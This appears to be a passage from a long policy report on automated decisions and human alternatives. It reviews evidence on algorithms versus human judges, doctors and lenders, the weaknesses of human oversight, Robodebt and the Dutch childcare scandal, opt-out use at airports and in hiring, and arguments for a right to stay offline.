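A more recent comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, examines bail in New York City, where judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. The researchers trained an algorithm on arrests from 2008 to 2013. They couldn't know whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so they made use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and courts assign cases more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and checked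 which of them the algorithm would have jailed to match the share jailed by stricter judges.

In a simulation of bail decisions, an algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court.

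The algorithm never decided a real case, though, and judges don't always act on the scores they are given. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in which giving judges the scores had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

### Doctors, lenders and recruiters

In a study of simulated medical cases, an AI system made more accurate diagnoses than a group of generalist physicians. Microsoft published the study in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI models act as a panel of doctors and debate the diagnosis. Both the system and the physicians asked questions and ordered tests before committing to an answer. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%, according to Microsoft AI's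 *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation can't show whether patients would get better. A case file also provides a clear answer to every question, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or mention it only when leaving. The technology site TechCrunch objected to the choice of physicians, because hospitals give such hard cases to specialists or teams, not generalists, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a South Korean news report. The same report says that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

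An earlier *Science* study, from April 2026, used real emergency records from 76 patients at one hospital. At triage, an OpenAI model was right, or nearly so, in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for two physicians. In another of the study's experiments, physicians choosing a treatment plan scored 34% on their own and 41% with GPT-4, an older model. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, so having a physician in charge did not improve on the model's score. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, commenting to the Science Media Centre, suspects that the physicians unconsciously deferred to the model.

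A lending decision is less likely than a diagnosis to have a right answer that somebody can check later. *Rise of the Machines* (2025), by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, reports a randomised experiment in American car lending. Loans underwritten by software made 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than loans underwritten by staff. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software did better on riskier and more complicated ones.

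These results measure the outcome the lender cares about. Applicants whom the software wrongly refuses get no loan to repay, so they don't appear in the default figures. The experiment gives Ruth good reason to expect that a loan officer would judge risk worse than the software, but it doesn't show how often either of them turns away people who would have repaid.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) describes an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. An AI voice agent interviewed some applicants and human recruiters interviewed the others, but recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers, and their retention after a month was 17% higher. Software may therefore be good at gathering information for decisions that people make.

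Automation has a less encouraging record in welfare than in lending. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag benefit applications for investigation, and its developers corrected an early bias against people without Dutch nationality. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that, in a later trial on real applications, the model was biased in the other direction and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it. Some of the difference from lending is probably due to the data, because a lender learns which of its loans went bad, while a welfare office learns about mistakes mostly in the claims it investigates.

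### Consistency and bias

People in the same job can make very different decisions. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Software gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts.

Software treats identical cases alike only as long as the model stays the same. In a college admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, two models that differed only in the years of their training data often ranked the same applicant differently. They disagreed most in the middle of the ranking, where admissions decisions are hardest. An agency that retrains its model every year may therefore score the same claim differently from one year to the next. Applicants to a court can at least compare their judges'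 records, but few people would know that a model had changed.

People and software can both be biased, and the evidence on whether people correct a biased model is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A 2022 study cited by Lee and colleagues found that the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated, and that staff narrowed it to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges who received recommendations based on risk scores overrode them to set harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

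People can also adopt a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs with the help of simulated AI systems, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With a biased system, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

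### Can people catch the software's mistakes?

Most laws on automated decisions assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined the evidence behind 41 policies he had collected. Some restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that staff must keep their discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful". He concluded that most research contradicts all three approaches.

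People tend to defer to automated systems even when other evidence contradicts them. Police in London who checked a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. When people do overrule software, they often choose the wrong cases. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions frequently ignored recommendations to release defendants.

The usual remedies for deference to software don't help much. Studies have found that explaining a model's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and that training reduces deference but doesn't eliminate it. Green thinks the problem is the task of checking the software. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its errors, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

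He also argues that a human check can make matters worse by shielding an agency from blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline, while the people who had chosen the system did not have to defend it.

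The admissions experiment looks like good news by comparison. The higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by only an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment can rule out an effect much larger than one point, but that is a fairly loose limit. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would improve their chances by about a quarter.

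The result also doesn't show that the officers caught any errors. They may have given the score little attention, or they may have relied on it while ignoring small differences. Lee and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their design, and they explicitly decline to treat the result as proof of effective oversight.

Green's review is more pessimistic than the evidence warrants for cases like Ruth's. In most of the studies he relies on, people second-guess a forecast that nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Ruth's refusal depended on a fact that could be checked against her payslips. The Allegheny County staff seem to have had a similar advantage, as they were less likely to follow the score when its estimate of the risk was wrong, even though departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

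### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with what the person had reported each fortnight. People who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore seemed to have earned money while on benefits, and they had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year, and the scheme raised this to about 20,000 a week. According to the 2021 Federal Court judgment approving a settlement, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

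In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters. It made many of them repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. An early official count found about 26,000 victims, and the government later recognised many more. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. From 2013 the authority had used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials manually reviewed the claims with the highest risk scores but were not told why the model had picked them.

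### Would an opt-out have helped?

An opt-out would have helped some Australians, because an officer who asked for payslips before raising a debt would often have found that nothing was owed. But the letters didn't make clear that the debts came from averaging, so few people would have known there was anything to opt out of.

Those who did challenge their debts had limited influence on the scheme. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings without appealing, which kept the question away from a higher body whose decision would have been public and binding on the department. It went on averaging other people's incomes for more than two years. The government gave up in November 2019, after Deanna Amato, a former student backed by a legal aid service, took a test case to the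 Federal Court. An opt-out could have had the same effect as the tribunal's rulings, by removing the people most likely to complain and leaving everyone else in the scheme.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an opt-out from solely automated decisions wouldn't have applied, because officials made the decisions. Parents who avoided the risk model would still have faced officials enforcing the same harsh repayment rule, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Having people involved at every stage did not protect these families, because those people were following an unjust rule and some of them assumed the worst about the parents.

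A check on the system as a whole might have stopped both schemes. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval. Australian officials had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. If the department had been required to publish its legal justification, someone outside would probably have spotted the problem before the letters went out.

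### When a person helps

Human review is most likely to correct errors when the reviewer uses facts that the software lacks, such as Ruth's payslips. Lee and colleagues cite a trial at Georgia State University in which about two-thirds of advisers' interventions with students plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have. Studies that Green cites found that reviewers are also less likely to defer to a score if they have to reach a provisional view before seeing it.

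If the officer has the same file as the software and simply trusts her instincts over its result, she will probably add noise. Ruth may gain or lose depending on which officer she gets, but on average she is likely to lose. This is especially true of predictions based on stable patterns, such as whether borrowers will repay, where the software draws on far more cases than any officer has seen.

A human reviewer provides only the appearance of oversight when she can't change the result, has no time to read the file, or never learns whether her decisions were right. An agency can test its reviewers by giving them some files with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch. It can also record how often they overturn the software's decisions, and why. If reviewers find outdated payroll data in fifty cases in a month, the agency should correct the data for everyone and reopen the refusals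 of people who never asked for a review.

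## Do people want a human option, and do they use it?

People tend to tell researchers they would rather have a person involved in decisions about them. Yet many choose the automated option when they can, and others never learn that they have a choice. Nobody knows how many people would use a general opt-out, because organisations have rarely had to offer one. California's opt-out doesn't bind businesses until January 2027, US federal agencies had to provide theirs for only about four months, and the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how many people ask for human review. The best evidence comes from hiring and American airports.

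### What 1,919 job seekers preferred

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed each of 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems varied in who decides (AI alone, a human choosing among the applicants who pass an AI screen, or a human who receives AI suggestions) and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly reject (10%, 20% or 30%). They also varied in whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out (a human evaluation from the start), an appeal (a human re-review after a rejection) or an independent audit for bias.

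People picked systems with an opt-out 56.5% of the time and systems without one 43.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues set every feature at random, so the two groups of systems were otherwise similar on average, and the gap of about 13 percentage points (reported as 0.129) is the effect of the opt-out.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people choose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
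| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human decides among those who pass an AI screen, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal to a human | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

Putting a human in charge affected people's choices about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of a fifth of all qualified applicants. People slightly preferred an appeal to an opt-out, which gives mild support to California's decision to let companies offer an appeal instead.

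The effect of 0.287 is an average, so it doesn't mean that 29% of people want a human. A few people who care a lot can raise it as much as many who care a little. About 77% of respondents picked systems with a human more often than systems where AI decided alone, but that figure is rough because each person made only eight choices.

People may also have responded to the words "human decides" without thinking through what they would get. If AI screens applicants first, those it rejects never reach a human, so the decision about them is solely automated. Respondents still liked this arrangement almost as much as one where a human decides every case.

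### Does an opt-out matter more when the software errs more?

Wang and colleagues found no evidence that people valued an opt-out more when the software rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10%. An increase would be expected if people wanted the opt-out as protection against mistakes. Because a study with too little data can miss a real difference, they used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference large enough to matter.

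Before seeing the results, the researchers decided to treat a change of up to 5 percentage points as negligible. As wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, the estimated effect of the opt-out increased by 0.5 points, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 1.6 to a rise of 2.6. The whole interval lies within the 5-point limit, so the change counts as negligible. The same was true of the appeal and the bias audit.

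If anything, people valued a human decision less when the system made more mistakes. Its advantage over AI alone was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest. That drop wasn't significant in a different statistical model, and Wang and colleagues give it little weight.

Wang and colleagues think applicants may value procedures such as an appeal or an opt-out partly for their own sake, for example as a sign of respect. This would support the argument from dignity, but the experiment can't show it. The researchers acknowledge that applicants may doubt that an appeal works at a company that makes so many mistakes. They also never stated how accurate the human in the opt-out was, and respondents may have assumed that a firm with bad software has bad recruiters.

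Some respondents may instead have just counted the good features. Respondents valued the opt-out the same whether AI decided alone or a human was already involved, although someone who wants a human evaluation has much less need to request one when a human decides anyway. People who count features this way would also value the opt-out equally at every error rate.

The job seekers' choices were hypothetical, and they could opt out without any penalty, whereas opting out would have put Ruth in a queue for an officer. They also couldn't reject both systems. They came from an online panel that doesn't represent all job seekers, and three-quarters said an AI had already evaluated them. All lived in one country and considered one kind of decision. A job seeker who dislikes a company's software can apply elsewhere, but Ruth has only one housing agency.

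### Experiments that found weaker preferences

The preference for humans was much smaller when people judged decisions about others. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between two decision-makers for either bail or bank loans. Participants saw figures for each one's mistakes, such as how many borrowers defaulted and how many applicants were wrongly refused. When the choice was between a human and an algorithm, people were 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the human for bail and 4.3 points more likely for loans.

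In the bail scenario, respondents would on average have chosen the algorithm as often as the human judge if the defendants it released had committed crimes at a rate 8 points lower than those the judge released. Some respondents already favored the algorithm. About a third believed that algorithms are both fairer and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time.

The gap between Bansak and Paulson's 4 to 8 points and Wang and colleagues' 27 or so probably has several causes. The job seekers were choosing who would judge them, and people tend to react differently when the decision is about them. Hiring may also seem more personal than lending. But most of the gap could come from the options offered, since Bansak and Paulson's respondents had to choose between a human and an algorithm, while the job seekers could have both.

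Loan applicants seem to care less about who reviews a decision than about how the review works. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues in which rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to the reviewer's identity. They also cite a 2023 loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, where adding a human supervisor didn't make the process seem fairer to people, but explanations and a chance to contest the decision did. If that holds for benefits, Ruth might have preferred getting a corrected payroll figure in two days to waiting five weeks for an officer.

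*Artificial fairness?*, a policing experiment, found that participants trusted a human's decision more than an algorithm's when it concerned an area, but trusted the two roughly equally when it concerned an individual. A successful outcome raised trust in both cases.

Human review can also make people think better of the organisation that rejected them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to a company when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. This gives companies a reason to offer review, even if it is only a token one, since applicants can't see how carefully the manager read the file.

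### What applicants do when they can choose

Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment in the Philippines also let some applicants choose between a human recruiter and an AI voice agent for their interview, and 78% chose the AI.

This finding does not directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the applicants accepted automated contact knowing that a human recruiter would make every hiring decision. That is close to the arrangement the American job seekers liked best. The applicants wanted entry-level customer service jobs and mostly had a good opinion of AI, so professionals in Europe might choose differently.

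Other applicants had to talk to the AI, and 5% of them ended the interview because they refused to. The researchers assigned people at random, so the groups are comparable. Roughly one applicant in five wanted a human when asking for one was easy, far more than the 5% who ended the interview. An agency that counted only the people who gave up on its app would therefore miss most of those who would take a human alternative if it offered one.

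Other employers have lost far more applicants. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews on a recruitment platform, found that 75% of the candidates invited to an AI interview didn't complete it. Most of them probably had reasons other than the AI. Completion depended more on how keenly candidates were looking for a job than on how well they were likely to do, and many people skip any extra step in an application. But some may have objected to the AI, and an employer that sees only the applicants who finish can't tell how many did.

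### Saying no to the airport camera

For several years, travellers at American airports have been able to refuse an automated identity check before it happens. At security checkpoints, the federal Transportation Security Administration (TSA) photographs passengers and uses software to compare the picture with their identity document. Anyone may decline and have an officer check the document instead. The TSA promises that this takes no longer and that travellers keep their place in the queue. By mid-2025 the cameras were in more than 250 airports.

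*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), published by the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against harm from AI, analysed 420 travellers' reports on trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Of the 411 travellers who said whether they had asked to opt out of being scanned, 237 had. Of those, 195 succeeded, 29 failed, and 13 couldn't tell whether an officer had scanned them.

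The 174 who didn't ask gave these reasons:

| Reason for not asking | Travellers |
|---|---|
| Did not know they could | 83 |
| Scanned before they had a chance | 48 |
| Uncomfortable asking, or afraid of the consequences | 35 |
| Simply did not ask | 8 |

These figures can't show how often travellers in general opt out. The group recruited respondents through its website, newsletters and social media while telling people about the right to opt out, and people who don't mind the cameras had little reason to fill in the form. The reports are much better evidence of what happens to people who do mind. Even among these unusually well-informed respondents, 83 didn't know they could refuse.

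Only 1% of the travellers said an officer had told them that the scan was optional, and more than half saw no sign about opting out. Some officers gave false information, including that the scan was compulsory or that the traveller would go on a list. One passenger in Las Vegas waited about ten minutes while an officer closed her lane and checked the documents by hand. Another passenger at the same airport that month asked to skip the photo and went straight through.

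The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found similar problems. Signs and officers often failed to make clear that the scan was voluntary, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. A TSA agent told Senator Jeff Merkley, a prominent critic of the programme, that opting out would cause delays. The right to decline rests on TSA policy. EPIC (2025) and other groups have backed a Senate bill that would write it into law.

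### Why people might not ask

People may rarely use an opt-out for at least four reasons: they don't know about it, it takes time or effort, they fear a penalty, or they don't care. Each calls for a different response. For example, if few people opt out because the signs are too small to notice, a government might wrongly conclude that the right is pointless.

Complaint figures can also understate objections. The TSA, which receives about 2,000 reports from the public every day, identified 97 complaints about facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024. But its complaint form had no category for facial recognition, according to Buolamwini and colleagues, who received more than 800 accounts themselves.

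Lack of notice clearly explains some of the low use at airports, since it was the most common reason travellers gave for not asking. Lack of notice is probably at least as common elsewhere. Many people don't know when software is deciding about them, some wrongly believe the GDPR lets them opt out in advance, and investigators found few of the notices that New York's hiring law requires. But that doesn't explain why most of the applicants in the Philippines chose the AI interviewer, since they all knew they could have a human one.

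Time and effort also affect whether people opt out. Thirty of the travellers mentioned the queue or the risk of missing a flight, and some of them would otherwise have opted out. The TSA is making the scan more attractive with its PreCheck Touchless ID lane, which identifies enrolled passengers by their faces. The lane was due to reach 65 airports in spring 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TSA's faster PreCheck lane is expanding to more airports* (2026). Travellers who choose this faster lane may be happy to be scanned, or may accept it only to avoid a longer queue.

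Fear of a penalty is harder to measure, because frightened people may not admit it and some fears are justified. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a paper by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used the Philippine data to model what happens when employers learn something from an applicant's choice of interviewer. In their model, applicants gain from having the choice if employers ignore it, but if employers take it into account, stronger applicants benefit and weaker ones do worse than if the company had assigned interviewers at random.

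Organisations could see a request for a human as a good sign or a bad one. In the Philippines, the job applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores, so an employer might have thought better of those who asked for a human. A fraud department, though, could easily suspect that people who avoid its software have something to hide. An opt-out law should therefore forbid organisations to hold the choice against people, and should keep it out of the data that the software or the officer sees.

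Air travellers who don't use the human option are probably mostly indifferent to biometrics or in favour of them. In a survey by the US Travel Association, an industry group, and the polling firm Ipsos, 78% of travellers supported the TSA's use of biometrics and only 4% were concerned about their privacy when flying, according to Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics one thing most Americans agree on*. The industry had an interest in this result because it wants faster queues, while the Algorithmic Justice League had an interest in finding unhappy travellers. Both could be right, because a large majority can be content while a minority tries to refuse and is treated badly.

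An experiment could separate these explanations. The TSA could have officers in some lanes ask every traveller whether they want a photo or a manual check, and use only the sign in other lanes. If many more people opted out when asked, ignorance or embarrassment had been holding them back. If even more opted out once manual checks were as quick as the camera, time had been a reason too. A housing agency could run the same test with a question on its claim form, if it had enough officers for everyone who said yes.

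## Should people be free to live without the internet or a smartphone?

Few Europeans now live without the internet altogether, but many who go online would struggle if they had to use it for everything. In 2025, 94% of people in the EU had used the internet in the previous three months, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *How Europeans use internet*. About 4% of those aged 16 to 74, or roughly 13 million people, had never used it, according to osna.fm's *Over 2.1 Million Adults Still Have Never Used the Internet*. A much larger share, 40%, lacked basic digital skills, according to *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat counts people as having these skills only if they can do something in each of several areas, so the 40% probably include some who could complete Ruth's claim form easily and others who would get stuck on the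 first page.

Less than 1% of people in Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg never go online, compared with around 10% in Croatia, Portugal and Greece, according to Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics*. In Germany the share fell from 6% in 2021 to 3% in 2025, although it was still 10% among people aged 65 to 74. The headline figures exclude people over 74, who are the most likely to be offline.

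Not everyone who uses the internet uses it to deal with the state. In 2025 about 72% of people in the EU visited a public authority's website or app, according to Eurostat's *E-government services used by 72% of people in the EU* (2026). The share ranged from 98% in Denmark to 24% in Romania. Some of the rest had no need to deal with an authority that year, or lived where authorities offered few services online.

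### Can't, can't afford to, or would rather not

Eurostat's 2025 survey asked people who don't go online why. The possible answers, listed on the European Institute for Gender Equality's dataset page *Individuals*, include having no need for the internet, finding it difficult, lacking access suited to a disability, and having concerns about it. These answers are hard to interpret because someone who finds the internet confusing may prefer to say that she doesn't need it.

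The share of poor people who can't afford the internet varies widely between countries. In 2022 a quarter of Romanians at risk of poverty (those with less than 60% of the national median income) couldn't afford an internet connection, compared with 1% in Denmark and Finland, according to Euronews' *Millions in the EU still unable to afford internet* (2023).

Of the reasons people stay offline, choice is the hardest to measure. A preference for offline life is unlikely to be ten times as common in Greece as in Denmark, so most Greeks who have never gone online probably lack skills, money or a reason to start. But the Danish figure doesn't show that hardly any Danes would like to stay offline, because Denmark requires most residents to have a digital mailbox. The statistics also miss people who refuse only some technology. Ruth's colleague Ines counts as an internet user although she doesn't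 want her payslips on her smartphone, and Ruth counts as one because she borrowed her nephew's phone.

### When a benefit becomes harder to reach

Researchers have measured what happened when governments in the United States and India made benefits harder to get, although none of the services was digital-only.

The US Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices between 2000 and the mid-2010s. Staff in these offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide whether they are disabled. The agency tended to close offices in areas with fewer people and fewer applications, so comparing these areas with ones that kept their offices could have been misleading. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) instead compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. They found that the timing of the closures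 was effectively random.

After a closure, applications from the surrounding area fell by 10% and the number of people who received a benefit fell by 16%. For example, if 100 people had applied before and 50 had succeeded, 90 would now apply and 42 would succeed. Eight of the ten people who no longer applied would therefore have qualified.

This contradicts a well-known economic argument that hassle can be useful. In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser suggested that tiresome procedures might put off people who didn't really need help, because their time was worth more. Deshpande and Li point out that procedures demanding mental effort rather than time can do the opposite. The closures most deterred people with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions.

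Average waiting times at the remaining offices rose by only about five minutes, and the drive to the nearest one by only about ten. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices, 42% to other costs of switching offices and only 4% to the longer drive. Much of the contact was by phone, which may explain why congestion mattered much more than distance.

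The study is mixed evidence on digital-only services. Applications fell even though people could still use another office or the phone, and could apply online for one of the two disability programmes. Removing the other offices and the phone line as well would probably have put off more people. But the data end in 2015, and today's claimants may be better at using websites. The results also suggest that losing the staff mattered more than losing the building, so a well-staffed phone line might have prevented much of the fall in applications.

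Indiana came closer to ending in-person service. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion to process applications for food assistance, cash aid for families and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Local caseworkers had guided claimants through the process. Under the new system, claimants applied online or through a call centre, where they reached a different person each time. The system also rejected paper documents, so people had to find and resubmit documents that the state already held.

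IBM introduced the system in 59 of Indiana's 92 counties before poor performance halted the expansion in January 2009. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares counties with and without it, using records on nearly three million recipients. Food assistance cases in the two groups of counties had followed parallel trends for 18 years beforehand. A year after the change, enrolment was 15% lower for food assistance, 24% lower for cash aid and 4% lower for Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. Much of the difference between the programmes came from how often people had to prove again that they qualified, which was every six months for cash aid and usually every twelve for Medicaid. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the state had scrapped the system.

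Wu and Meyer found that the new system mostly put off people who were less in need at the first application, but at renewal it mostly removed people with lower incomes, less education and more disabilities. An agency that looked only at new claims might have concluded that the system was working well. Agencies that, like Kela, cancel some benefits automatically when a customer misses a request could lose the same groups of people.

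The Indiana figures measure the effect of a badly run remote service, not of moving online in itself. The call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered and by early 2009 had lost nearly 283,000 documents. State officials still made the final decisions on eligibility. People could also phone, but sometimes the phone was the obstacle. IBM required a deaf claimant to have a telephone interview, and another woman lost her Medicaid because she missed her interview while in hospital with terminal cancer. A right to avoid the internet wouldn't have helped either of them, but a caseworker they could visit or write to might have.

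In the Indian state of Jharkhand, poor families could still collect subsidised food in person at a local shop, but the state began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied this change in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, partly through a randomised experiment covering about 15 million people, in which some areas introduced the check before others. On its own, the check didn't reduce theft of grain, and people who hadn't registered an Aadhaar number received about 10% less food.

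The state then used the electronic records to decide how much grain each shop should receive. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Drèze and his co-authors, disputes that this was a trade-off, arguing that the phase in which corruption fell was too short to change the overall picture of "pain without gain".

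The recipients in Jharkhand didn't need a smartphone, and they dealt with a shopkeeper in person. Their experience shows that in-person service can still exclude people if it requires a digital check. The same risk exists in Vietnam, where officials check a digital identity account even when someone hands in papers. The size of the losses in Jharkhand depended on local details, such as how many people had registered, so it can't be used to predict how many Europeans a housing app would exclude.

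All this evidence concerns people who wanted a benefit but couldn't complete the procedure. It strengthens Ruth's case considerably, but Ines could complete the procedure and would rather not, so she needs a different argument.

### Arguments for a right to stay offline

Ines might first appeal to autonomy, the idea that people should decide how to live. Kużelewska and colleagues argued in 2025 that this includes deciding how much to use technology, whether people are enthusiastic about it, cautious or opposed on principle. They agree with the French scholar Julien Rossi that somebody may want to be offline for no particular reason. On this view, Ines doesn't have to prove that the app is unsafe, just as she wouldn't have to explain why she doesn't want a television.

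Laukyte (2023), in *Understanding Freedom in the Age of Machines*, connects the freedom to live without the internet or a smartphone to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's negative freedom, the area in which a person can act without interference from others. She finds that the law protects only a small area of freedom from digital technology. This protection includes limits on automated decisions, the right in some countries to ignore work messages after hours, and the right in Spain to deal with the authorities on paper.

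Negative freedom is usually easy to respect, since others only have to leave the person alone. But someone who lives without the internet may need a paper form, which somebody has to print, read and type in. Her argument for one is stronger when the state requires something of her, such as a tax return, because the state is then not leaving her alone and is deciding how she must comply. When she chooses to claim a benefit, she is asking for a service as well as for freedom. Still, the law entitles her to the benefit, and an agency that accepts claims only through an app makes using the app a condition of that entitlement.

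Privacy gives Ines a more specific reason. *Is There a Right to Offline Alternatives in a Digital World?* (Obersteller, Matzner and colleagues, 2017) asks whether people could reasonably demand to lead a non-digital life as more and more ordinary devices connect to the internet, and considers both the benefits to society of such a right and the damage it might do. Kużelewska and colleagues quote its argument that being offline is the "default setting" of privacy, so anyone who wants to move people away from it has to justify this. The GDPR's principle that organisations should collect no more data than they need also supports this view.

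Privacy often justifies a better digital service rather than an offline route. If Ines hands in a paper form, a clerk types it into the same database, so the agency ends up with the same payslips. The only data she avoids sharing is the extra data a phone can reveal, such as her location, her device or what a tracker in the app records. The agency could meet much of her objection by removing the trackers or accepting claims through an ordinary web page.

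The right to equality protects people whose age, disability or poverty keeps them offline. But Kużelewska and colleagues accept that people who don't use technology aren't a protected group in their own right, so this right does little for a healthy 35-year-old who has a new phone but would rather not use it.

Freedom of expression is perhaps the least obvious basis. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an Icelandic taxi driver who had refused to belong to a drivers' association, because freedom of association includes the freedom not to join. Kużelewska and colleagues argue by analogy that freedom of expression includes the freedom not to use a particular channel. Their argument is weak for a housing claim, which is hardly an expression of opinion, but more convincing for information that everybody needs. If a city announced the location of polling stations or a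 health warning only on its website, people without the internet would lose access to that information, even though nobody had censored anything.

### The right not to use a right

*Digital Citizenship and the Right Not to Use the Internet* (Kużelewska, Tomaszuk and colleagues, 2026) also draws on an argument by the Italian legal scholar Paolo Passaglia. Courts in many countries have held that a freedom includes the choice not to use it, such as the choice to stay silent or to have no religion. Passaglia argues that if access to the internet is a right, as many lawyers and campaigners now say, then people should also be free not to use the internet.

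Some rights come with a duty to use them. Children, for example, have a right to education but can't refuse to go to school. The same article reports Georgios Terzis's suggestion that access to the digital world might be similar, as something the state must provide and people have some duty to use. But the usual reason for compulsory schooling is that children can't yet judge what they will need, which doesn't apply to Ines.

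Even if the analogy holds, it gives Ines only the freedom to refuse. An atheist may stay away from church, but that freedom doesn't oblige the state to offer him a secular version of everything the church provides. But he could fairly complain if a church were the only place to register a birth. A digital-only agency puts her in a similar position, so the argument is strongest against public authorities and companies that people can't avoid.

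### A new right, or the old ones?

Lawyers who support people's freedom to stay offline disagree about whether it needs a right of its own. Sceptics worry about "inflation", in which each new right makes the existing ones less valuable. They add that courts can adapt old rights to new conditions, as they did when they found that freedom of expression covers access to the internet.

In their 2025 article, Kużelewska and colleagues mostly agree and regard a separate human right as unrealistic for now. One reason they give is that human rights are universal, but a right not to use the internet would matter only in some regions, since only 39% of people in Africa have access. This is a weak reason, because everyone can hold a right that few people currently need. The right to a fair trial, for example, doesn't depend on how many people are facing one.

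Supporters of an explicit right reply that it would make clear to legislators, without years of court cases, that they can't force people online. The 2026 article gives more weight to this benefit. Dao describes a right meant both to protect people's freedom to stay offline and to secure their access to public services, courts and equal treatment.

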